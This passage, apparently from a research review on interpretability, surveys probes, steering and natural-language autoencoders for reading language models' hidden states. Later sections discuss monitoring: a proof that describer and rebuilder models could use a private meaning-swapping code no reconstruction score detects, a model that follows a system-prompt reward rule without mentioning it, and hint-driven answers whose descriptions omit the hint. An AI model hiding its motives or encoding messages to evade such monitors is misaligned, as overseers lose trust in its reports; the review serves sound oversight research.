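where β sets the strength. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to p.) Suppose that a head divides its attention between two tokens, 0.8 and 0.2, and their priorities are 0.1 and 0.4. With β = 1, both products are 0.08, so each token now gets half of the attention.

The models had to judge whether statements about a program's output were true. On one collection, renaming lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5 to 40.2 per cent, and steering raised it to 78.3. Steering helped much less on another collection, where a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 79.0 to 66.9 per cent under four kinds of obfuscation and recovered only to 70.3. Prompting the models to focus on the same code generally worked less well than steering. Steering didn't help when the obfuscation rewrote a single expression, such as `a+b` as `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`,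 because the model was already attending to the right code.

Steering does not change the program's text, so some failures on obfuscated code evidently come from where the model directs its attention. But Qwen did better on renamed programs with steering than on the originals without it, so steering may help with any program. Rong and colleagues would also need to steer the model on the original programs to find out how much of the gain comes from undoing the effect of renaming. If true and false statements were about equally common, guessing would have scored higher than 40.2 per cent, so some of the errors may have been unusable answers.

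### When it makes sense to trust a name

People use names too. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which obfuscation made people worse at predicting outputs and misleading names pushed them into slower, step-by-step reasoning. It would be strange to criticise a model for reading `after_discount` as a sign of what the author wanted. Whether a reader should use a name depends on the question:

P(output | code, input, name) = P(output | code, input)

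P(purpose | code, name) ≠ P(purpose | code)

A program's names can reveal a great deal about its purpose, even though they add nothing about its output once the complete code and the input are known. So the drop in summary scores on ClassEval isn't a flaw in the models, and a person who had never seen the original names would probably also miss some of the purposes.

The first equation assumes a reader who can execute the code without mistakes. A reader who sometimes loses track could reasonably use the name as a check, even when predicting outputs. The name should then matter less when the code is easier to follow. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as text or number, in places where a few nearby lines were enough to determine it.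 Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points.

In another of their experiments, models had to choose which of two descriptions fitted a function. GPT-4o-mini was right 99.0 per cent of the time with the original names, and just as often with placeholders. Its accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent when the names came from the function that the wrong description belonged to. The placeholder result shows that the model could identify these functions from their structure, but misleading names often overrode that evidence. This is a serious weakness in a model used to review code, because a review should catch misleading names.

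### From answers to hidden states

All these experiments measure only a model's answers, except for steering, which changes attention but doesn't reveal what the hidden states represent. A wrong answer that fits the name could mean that the model never represented the code's behaviour, or that it represented both the behaviour and the purpose suggested by the name, then answered from the wrong one. Correctness probes, such as those in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, can't distinguish these cases because they predict only whether a program is correct.

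Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, came closest to separating the effect of what a program does from the effect of what its names suggest. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the code agreed with its names and comments. In the second, they changed a word, for example from "even" to "odd". In the third, they changed the code, for example from a 0 to a 1 in the test for even numbers. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the output, and their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the code conflicted with the words. Up to 49 per cent of a model's answers matched the words instead of the code. These rates overstate how often the problem occurs, since the researchers kept only functions whose conflict had misled at least one of the models.

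The models also wrote tests for the functions, and between 18 and 42 per cent of the expected values followed the words rather than the code's behaviour. Abdelsalam and colleagues count these as errors because they take the code's behaviour as the standard. But a test that follows the comment will fail on code that contradicts it, and so can reveal a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) raises the opposite worry, citing earlier work in which model-written tests tended to record what the code did, including its faults, which means they pass even when the code is wrong.

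Abdelsalam and colleagues then used activation patching to follow the conflict through the network. They copied single hidden states between two versions of a function and measured how much of the difference in the preferred answer each one transferred. The effect was strongest at three places:

| Place | Typical layer of the largest effect | Median share of the difference transferred |
|---|---|---|
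| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the top and bottom rows are almost inevitable, because copying a token's state at layer 2 is much like editing the word, and the last token's state near the end of the network already contains most of the answer. The middle row is the main finding. It shows that a few intermediate tokens carry part of the conflict, but not what they represent. A token could hold the purpose and the behaviour separately, or only a tendency towards one answer.

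No published study appears to have probed hidden states separately for what the programmer intended and what the code does. Such a study would need a probe for each, and programs in which the two often differ. The intended behaviour would also have to be inferable without a telltale word such as "ascending" in the function's name. For example, the surrounding program could pass the function's result to Python's `bisect`, which expects a list in ascending order. Editing how the hidden states represent the intended behaviour should change the model's summary of the function but not its prediction of the output, while editing how they represent the actual behaviour should change the prediction.

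The controls for the behavioural half already exist. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five models for the roles that variables play, such as keeping a running total or holding the best value found so far. They compared their probes with classifiers that used only the variable's name or only the text of the code. They also renamed variables neutrally, which lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 1.7 points, so the probes didn't depend much on the variable's own name. (*TypeProbe* (2026) found that probes for variable types were less robust, with misleading names making them confuse whole numbers and decimals.)

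In a harder test, Vasson and colleagues edited the code so that a variable no longer had its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, against 75 per cent for the classifier that used the code's text. But when used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables. The researchers also tried to change variables' roles by steering the models as they wrote programs. The roles often changed, but the code was usually incorrect when they did. Among programs that still passed their tests, steering had no clear advantage over random directions.

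## Whether a chat model represents what a person wants

Readers have to infer a programmer's purpose from names, comments and the surrounding code. People also infer each other's purposes in conversation, and *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives a standard philosophical account of how they do it. In one of its examples, someone asks how a friend who works in a bank is getting on, and is told that he likes his colleagues, "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker states only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but suggests more, perhaps that he is the sort of person who might steal. Grice calls such a suggestion an implicature. Listeners can work it out because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, so they look for the purpose of a remark that seems irrelevant.

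The same thing happens with everyday requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "Could you close the door?", which people take as a request even though it has the form of a question.

For Grice, what a speaker means depends on what they intend, and they must also intend the listener to recognise that intention. Someone who shows a friend a home-made birdhouse may hope for praise, but if they prefer to hide that hope, it isn't part of what they mean. Purpose, the third sense of meaning, therefore covers more than Grice's speaker meaning.

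### Two people share a birdhouse

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether chat models represent what a person wants from a reply. In each of 120 messages, someone shares a thing they have made. Half of the senders want it acknowledged and half want it criticised. For example, one sender says they rarely share things but are "proud of this one", while another tells the model to "be blunt" about the flaws. Both messages end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

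A linear probe had to predict the wish from the model's hidden state just before the reply. Because the endings are identical, the probe can't read the answer from the words at that position. But attention can carry a word such as "flaws" from the opening to the end, so the identical endings aren't enough to rule out a probe that merely detects words. Kwon added three controls:

- There were eight wordings of each wish. The probe trained on seven pairs of wordings and had to classify messages with the eighth.
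- A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but ignores their order, faced the same test. Its accuracy was 0.48, about the same as guessing.
- Kwon also trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, ten times at each layer, to see how well it could do by luck.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 36 layers:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Best accuracy with shuffled labels |
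|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In a deliberately flawed version, where the two wishes used different words and the probe had already seen the wordings, accuracy was 1.00 even at layer 6. Holding out wordings removed much of the probe's success in the early layers but not in the later ones. This suggests that the later layers represent something the different wordings share.

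The probe also reached 1.00 in five other models from four families, and 0.99 in versions of two models not yet trained as chat assistants. In another variant, every sender explicitly asked for either celebration or criticism, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a request. Its best accuracy was between 0.955 and 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for bag-of-words.

The 120 messages contain only sixteen different openings, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. Bag-of-words is also a weak baseline, because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated. A classifier using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, might well have generalised to new wordings too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes that comparison in a related experiment, in which probes predicted what capabilities a request calls for. On 220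 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B outperformed both word-based and sentence-embedding baselines. This makes it more plausible that Kwon's probe would also outperform a sentence-embedding classifier, but doesn't show that it would.

### When the sender doesn't state the wish

The main experiment doesn't involve Grice's distinction, because a sender who asks for the flaws has said what they want. Kwon's harder test does, because the sender gives only some context. If they say the object is a birthday present for their mother, that is supposed to imply that they want acknowledgement. If they say it is going into their portfolio, that is supposed to imply that they want criticism.

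The probe's accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.95 in the six models, and 0.93 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. A bag-of-words baseline reached 0.65, so the words alone were partly predictive. A probe trained only on stated wishes also correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon had written without a template.

The experiment's labels may not match what a person wants. Someone making a birthday present may be eager to hear about a flaw while there is still time to fix it, and someone with a finished portfolio may just want congratulations. Kwon chose both the two possible wishes and the contexts that count as implying them, so the experiment shows that models distinguish the contexts much as Kwon does. It does not show that they know what a particular person wants.

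Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might detect warmth instead of the wish. To separate the two, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish. A probe trained only on warm messages can't use warmth to tell the wishes apart, so if it still works on neutral messages, it must have learned something else.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
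| Warm or neutral messages | Messages of the same kind | 1.00 |
| Warm messages | Neutral messages | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Neutral messages | Warm messages | 0.75 to 0.80 |

The probe transferred, so warmth can't be the whole explanation. But it scored only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, and guessing would score 0.50. Much of what a probe learns from one kind of message seems specific to that kind.

Kwon also tried a pair of implied wishes in which a person with a difficulty wants either sympathy or a solution. The probe scored 0.71 to 0.86 across the six models, against 0.57 for bag-of-words. The finding therefore extends beyond people sharing their work, though in weaker form.

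### What the models replied

Kwon counted a reply as honouring the wish for acknowledgement if it didn't offer feedback. An automatic check looked for typical phrases and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88 per cent of 60 sampled replies. By default, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish in 65 per cent of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest.

Kwon then steered the models by adding the probe's weight vector w to the hidden state at one layer:

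h̃ = h + c n w / ‖w‖

Here n is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish 82 per cent of the time, and with c = 1 it did so 98 per cent of the time. At 1.5 its replies became incoherent. The results for all six models were:

| Model | Honoured by default (%) | Honoured with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
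| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

Only the first three models had a clear gap to close. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon didn't steer, honoured the wish 78 per cent of the time. Kwon doesn't claim that larger models are better at this, since Mistral-7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini did well.

The 98 per cent figure applies only to the start of a reply, because Kwon cut replies off at 40 tokens. In a separate test on 24 messages, steered replies from Qwen2.5-3B contained feedback 3 times when they were 45 tokens long and 17 times when they were 100 tokens long. The model congratulated the sender first, then went back to offering advice.

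An explicit instruction worked about as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B how to treat such messages, its replies followed the wish 93 per cent of the time. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45 per cent, perhaps because it prompted the model to help.

### Why the simple direction failed

Kwon first tried the usual steering vector at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. This vector is the average hidden state for one wish minus the average for the other. It didn't work, and strengthening it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. According to Kwon, this happened because the vector also included the model's habit of offering feedback on such messages.

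Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers, one for what the sender wants and one for the model's inclination to give unrequested feedback. The averages are (1, 2) for senders who want acknowledgement and (−1, 0) for those who want criticism. The difference is (2, 2), so adding it to a hidden state increases the unwanted inclination to give feedback as much as it increases the number for wanting acknowledgement.

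A probe also takes account of how much each number varies within the two groups. One standard linear classifier uses

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_C)

where μ_A and μ_C are the two averages and Σ describes the variation within the groups. If the first number has a variance of 0.5 and the second a variance of 10, the weights are 2/0.5 = 4 and 2/10 = 0.2. The habit now hardly contributes. Kwon's probe used logistic regression, which doesn't follow this formula exactly but also gives less weight to unreliable numbers.

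Kwon changed the layer from 24 to 30 at the same time, and says the experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. A later comparison suggests that the layer mattered a great deal. Steering Qwen2.5-3B at layer 24, apparently with the probe's weights, gave a rate of 67 per cent, hardly better than the default. At layer 28 the rate was 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues found a similar delay in code models, where answers became decodable several layers before the model could use them.

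The choice of direction also mattered, but the margin was narrow. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B on 24 messages. The model offered feedback on 17 when steered towards criticism and on 3 when steered towards acknowledgement, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions produced a difference that large, but one produced 13. For the choice between sympathy and a solution, the probe's direction was no better than random ones, so there is no evidence that the models use it.

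### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Kwon concludes that models represent what people want more reliably than they act on it. Similar claims about factual knowledge are common. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that a model's hidden states encode information about whether its answer is true, although their probes didn't generalise to every kind of task.

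Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using fifty questions, they subtracted a model's average hidden state for wrong answers from its average for right answers, then used the resulting direction to choose among the answers to new questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this worked better than choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid confident falsehoods, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7 to 80.4 per cent.

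The comparison favoured the hidden states, though, because the direction used fifty labelled examples and the model's own probabilities used none. Fifty examples could be enough to learn what a suitably cautious answer looks like, so even the large gain on TruthfulQA may not reflect hidden knowledge of the facts. When the direction was used to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, although perfect choices would have raised it by 10.7.

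In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how knowledge can seem to be missing from a model's output when it is there. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument it hadn't been trained on.

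They then looked at the margin between the model's two possible answers:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. Suppose that m is 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The model answers "yes" to all four, but m ranks both valid conclusions above the invalid ones, so a threshold of 3.5 would make every answer right. The real margins were also all positive, but they ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

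The probe was therefore better than the output by 0.076 at this size, and by only 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was in the output probabilities, but a badly placed threshold obscured it. They tested only artificial tasks and small models, so the share missing from the output could be larger with other tasks or models.

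Probes also look less remarkable when compared with other sources of information. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's long solution to a mathematics problem reached the right answer. A probe had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. In the standard test, probes on the model's own hidden states did no better than probes on another model's, so decodable information about correctness need not be unique to the model it came from.

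### Moving the threshold for everyone

Kwon's result concerns a different kind of information, so it doesn't directly contradict these findings. A question doesn't state whether an answer is true, so a model that represents this must have computed it or retrieved it from what it learned in training. But a message states or at least implies what its sender wants, so a model can represent that without hidden knowledge, and other models given the same message would probably do so too.

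Villuri and colleagues' explanation may still apply. Kwon compared a probe trained on labelled examples with the models' replies, for which nobody had adjusted the threshold for offering feedback. Kwon did not compare the probe with the probability that the model offers feedback after each message. If those probabilities separated the two wishes almost as well as the probe did, the model's output would already contain the information, and the models with a gap would just be offering feedback too often.

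Kwon's own figures point partly in this direction. The same steering vector, applied to senders who had asked for criticism, also reduced the feedback they got:

| Model | Feedback when the sender wants acknowledgement (%) | Feedback when the sender wants criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 → 2 | 77 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 → 5 | 80 → 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 15 | 68 → 42 |

Before steering, Qwen2.5-3B gave feedback 42 percentage points more often to people who wanted it than to people who didn't, so its replies already depended partly on what the sender wanted. Steering cut this difference to 5 points. More people who wanted acknowledgement got it, but that was because the model had almost stopped giving feedback to anyone. Llama-3.1-8B still had a difference of about 25 points after steering, which is closer to what a designer would want.

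Kwon argues that the vector changes the model's representation of what the person wants and doesn't just suppress feedback. A model that represented everyone as wanting acknowledgement would ignore requests for criticism. As further evidence, Kwon computed a separate direction for feedback from the model's replies, which was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13). But dissimilar directions can have the same effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, cites a study that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that produced the same behaviour.

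### Steering without decoding

Nadaf's own experiments concern the reverse of Kwon's gap, in which a vector changes the output even though a method for reading the hidden states finds no sign of the answer. They covered twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, in six models. For each task, Nadaf took the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without them, and added the difference to prompts that had none. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to prompts without the added vector and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens at any layer.

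With a pass mark of 10 per cent for each method, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With steering, the model got 88 per cent right, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6 per cent of unsteered prompts. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry an instruction, roughly "name the capital", rather than the answer.

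That reading is sensible and makes the result less surprising. The lens was applied to a run in which the model had no examples of the task, so the model may never have been retrieving the capital. The two methods were also scored differently. A steered reply was correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, but the lens was correct only if it gave the answer as the very next token. A reply of "the city of" followed by the right answer would therefore count as correct for steering but not for the lens.

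A more flexible probe, with a random-label control like Hewitt and Liang's, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried. But three of those five involve the colours of objects, where the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99 because a list of ten guesses covers most common colours. A probe could score only slightly higher, so these three cases provide little evidence of whether the information was there.

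This is consistent with Kwon, whose probe found the wish, and with Villuri and colleagues, who compared a probe with the output and didn't steer hidden states. If a lens or probe had found no trace of what the sender wanted, the model might still have represented it in another form. The best layer for reading something can be a poor one for changing it. Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, long before the lens could find an answer, whereas Kwon's didn't work until some layers after the probe became accurate.

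## Whether another model can describe a hidden state in words

Kwon's probe could tell senders who wanted acknowledgement from senders who wanted criticism because Kwon had labelled messages with those two wishes. If someone had shared a birdhouse to find out what it might sell for, the probe would still have returned one of those two labels, because a probe can only detect purposes that someone has labelled. Several newer methods avoid this limit by having a language model describe a hidden state in ordinary language. But language models can write a plausible description of almost anything, so the description may be wrong.

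### Putting a hidden state into a prompt

The simplest of these methods is Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. The researcher writes a prompt that leads the model to describe something, such as this invented one:

```
Oxygen: a gas that people breathe
Madrid: the capital of Spain
x:
```

Then the researcher saves the hidden state at a word in another text, such as "Jupiter", and uses it to replace the one at "x". If the model continues with "the largest planet", the saved state evidently contained something about Jupiter. Chen and colleagues moved the hidden states of code models similarly, but looked only for a digit.

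Patchscopes needs no extra training, but the model it uses has therefore not been trained to describe hidden states. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites a finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the injected state. For example, the model might describe a yellow banana even if the state came from a story about a purple one.

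### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models specifically to answer questions about hidden states. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. It works as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a text and save the hidden states of one or more tokens at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder token for each saved state, and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
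3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved state to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The addition in step 3 is

h̃ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where v is the saved state and h is the oracle's own. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so states from different layers arrive at a similar strength. If h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues add v instead of replacing h because replacement made the hidden states grow too long during training.

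The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the model under study had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about its behaviour. The second kind was yes-or-no questions based on seven existing collections of labelled texts. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved ones. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

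Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike their training. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. This is good evidence that the oracle reads the hidden states. The oracle was built from the original Gemma, which had never learned the secret words, so without reading the hidden states it could have named them only by a lucky guess.

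Another test used models trained on biographies of 100 invented people. The researchers saved the hidden states for a sentence giving only a person's name, then asked the oracle about that person's favourite food and other facts. In the open models, the trained oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for Patchscopes. The models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle missed most of the facts the models could give, although the hidden states for a name alone may not have contained them all.

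Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. An oracle might also answer yes just because the question suggests it, for example when asked whether a model has inferred that its user speaks Russian.

### Rebuilding the hidden state from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with questions. Their method uses two models. The describer D receives a hidden state h and writes a short text about it. The rebuilder R receives only that text and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the average of

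‖h − R(D(h))‖²

over many hidden states. R learns from this error directly. D chooses separate words, so it learns by reinforcement instead, becoming more likely to write descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though R keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. At first D writes nonsense about the vectors, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Before the main training, they trained D to write these guesses from the hidden states and R to rebuild the states from the guesses.

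They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − average ‖h − R(D(h))‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always answering with h̄, and 1 means it is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. They probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for this in advance.

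Editing a description can also change what the model does. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the hidden state at the end of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had R rebuild a hidden state from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt states at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

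This test is more convincing than one where the edit contains the word it is supposed to produce, such as changing "rabbit" to "mouse" to get a different rhyme. But R can convert any text into a vector, so "penalty" might have had the same effect even if the original description had never mentioned a reward. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

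### False claims about the input

The descriptions often contain clearly false claims about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training even as the reconstructions improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that for Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about a named entity and 24 per cent of claims about a detail.

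Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two ways to tell which claims to trust. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this measure was too noisy to judge individual claims. They could establish both patterns only for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what a model wants or suspects may not follow the same patterns.

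Zhang and Turner tested how much the initial guesses matter. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary guesses and one from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose:

| Initial guesses | Variance explained | Plausible claims after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. This may be partly because Claude kept quoting the text's last word correctly even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last token, reached 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that false claims can help if they vary with the text in a way that R can learn.

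Training did remove false content that was the same in every description. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The reconstruction error therefore discourages useless text, but not false text that is useful to R.

### A round trip without a reference text

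Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls the path from hidden state to text and back a "round trip". This is like checking a Finnish translation by having a second translator translate it back into English. The check is useful when no reference translation exists, but it fails if the second translator has learned to undo the first one's mistakes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let σ be any consistent exchange of texts, for example one that swaps "wants acknowledgement" and "wants criticism" wherever they occur, and let σ⁻¹ undo it. If D's descriptions go through σ and R applies σ⁻¹ before rebuilding, then

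R(σ⁻¹(σ(D(h)))) = R(D(h))

The reconstruction is exactly the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get every sender's wish backwards.

The proof shows that a private code could go unnoticed, but not that real autoencoders have one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French before passing them to R, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording or word order. The test probably wouldn't reveal swapped meanings, because "wants criticism" would be just as misleading in French.

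### Telling a true account from a near miss

Denamganaï treats training and use as two different communication games. In training, the listener R rebuilds one hidden state from one message. A person monitoring a model has to use the description to decide which of several accounts is true, but training never rewards D for writing descriptions that make this possible.

Denamganaï tested how well descriptions serve this purpose using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. He ran 96 conversations through Qwen2.5-7B and 93 through Gemma-3-12B to obtain hidden states. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. A second language model, acting as the judge, tried to pick the true account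 using either the conversation or a description of one hidden state from near the conversation's end. The score is the share of altered versions that the true account beats, with ties counting half.

A judge may do better than chance without any evidence, for instance because the rivals resemble each other. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation. The resulting score is the floor, and

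gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Evidence | Score against accounts of other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor for close rivals | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7 |
| The description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0 |

The description usually identified the right conversation but was little help in choosing between similar accounts of it. The gain was about 26 per cent for Gemma. An Activation Oracle's answer gave 19 per cent, and a list of words from the logit lens gave at most 7 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle, which received only a general request to describe the text and wasn't trained on the layer used.

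The missing details may never have been in the hidden state, since a single token near the end of a conversation needn't contain everything that came before it. A linear probe on the same states gained only 17 per cent. So the results show that the descriptions are vague, but not that D left out information it could have included.

Denamganaï's second experiment comes closer to showing that. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If a model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, in other prompts the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The text doesn't show whether the hint caused the answer, so the correct label comes from running the model again without the hint.

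On one set of questions, linear probes separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and the moment of answering. The probes were trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while D's descriptions were open-ended. A description that omits a motive is therefore poor evidence that the model has none. However, Denamganaï looked at only one token position, and descriptions at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

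### Proposing a phrase, then testing it

One way to limit invented descriptions is to make the guess and test it in separate steps. Gong and colleagues do this for concepts that take several tokens to write. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model probably has to represent the concept "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The Jacobian lens returns only single tokens, so at best it shows "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

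Their method, Concept Lens, has two stages:

1. Take high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first words, and have the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original text.
2. Put each phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Save the hidden states during the statement about Paris, subtract what is common to all phrases, and compare the result with the hidden state under study.

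The second stage ignores how readily the model produced the phrase, so a phrase does not score higher just because it is familiar. Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences that required an unstated concept, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of the sentences with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with a newer variant, the R-lens. The figure was 21.7 per cent for a method that relies on a fixed list of concepts.

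When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten 80 to 99 per cent of the time. The main weakness is therefore that the first stage often fails to propose the right phrase.

Gong and colleagues also swapped one concept's direction for another's in the hidden states. Depending on the model and lens, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for random directions, so the models evidently use at least some of these concepts. In an example more closely related to a speaker's purpose, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when the context made a phrase sarcastic and 4,930th when it made the same phrase sincere. This is a single chosen example, but it illustrates well what the method could find without labelled examples of sarcasm.

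### A plausible purpose from the wrong source

A purpose is especially easy to make up. Consider the function that returns `rows[1:]`, which one programmer wrote to remove a table's header and another to discard a sensor's first reading. A describer can combine the hidden state with what it knows about code in general:

p(purpose | h) ∝ p(h | purpose) × p(purpose)

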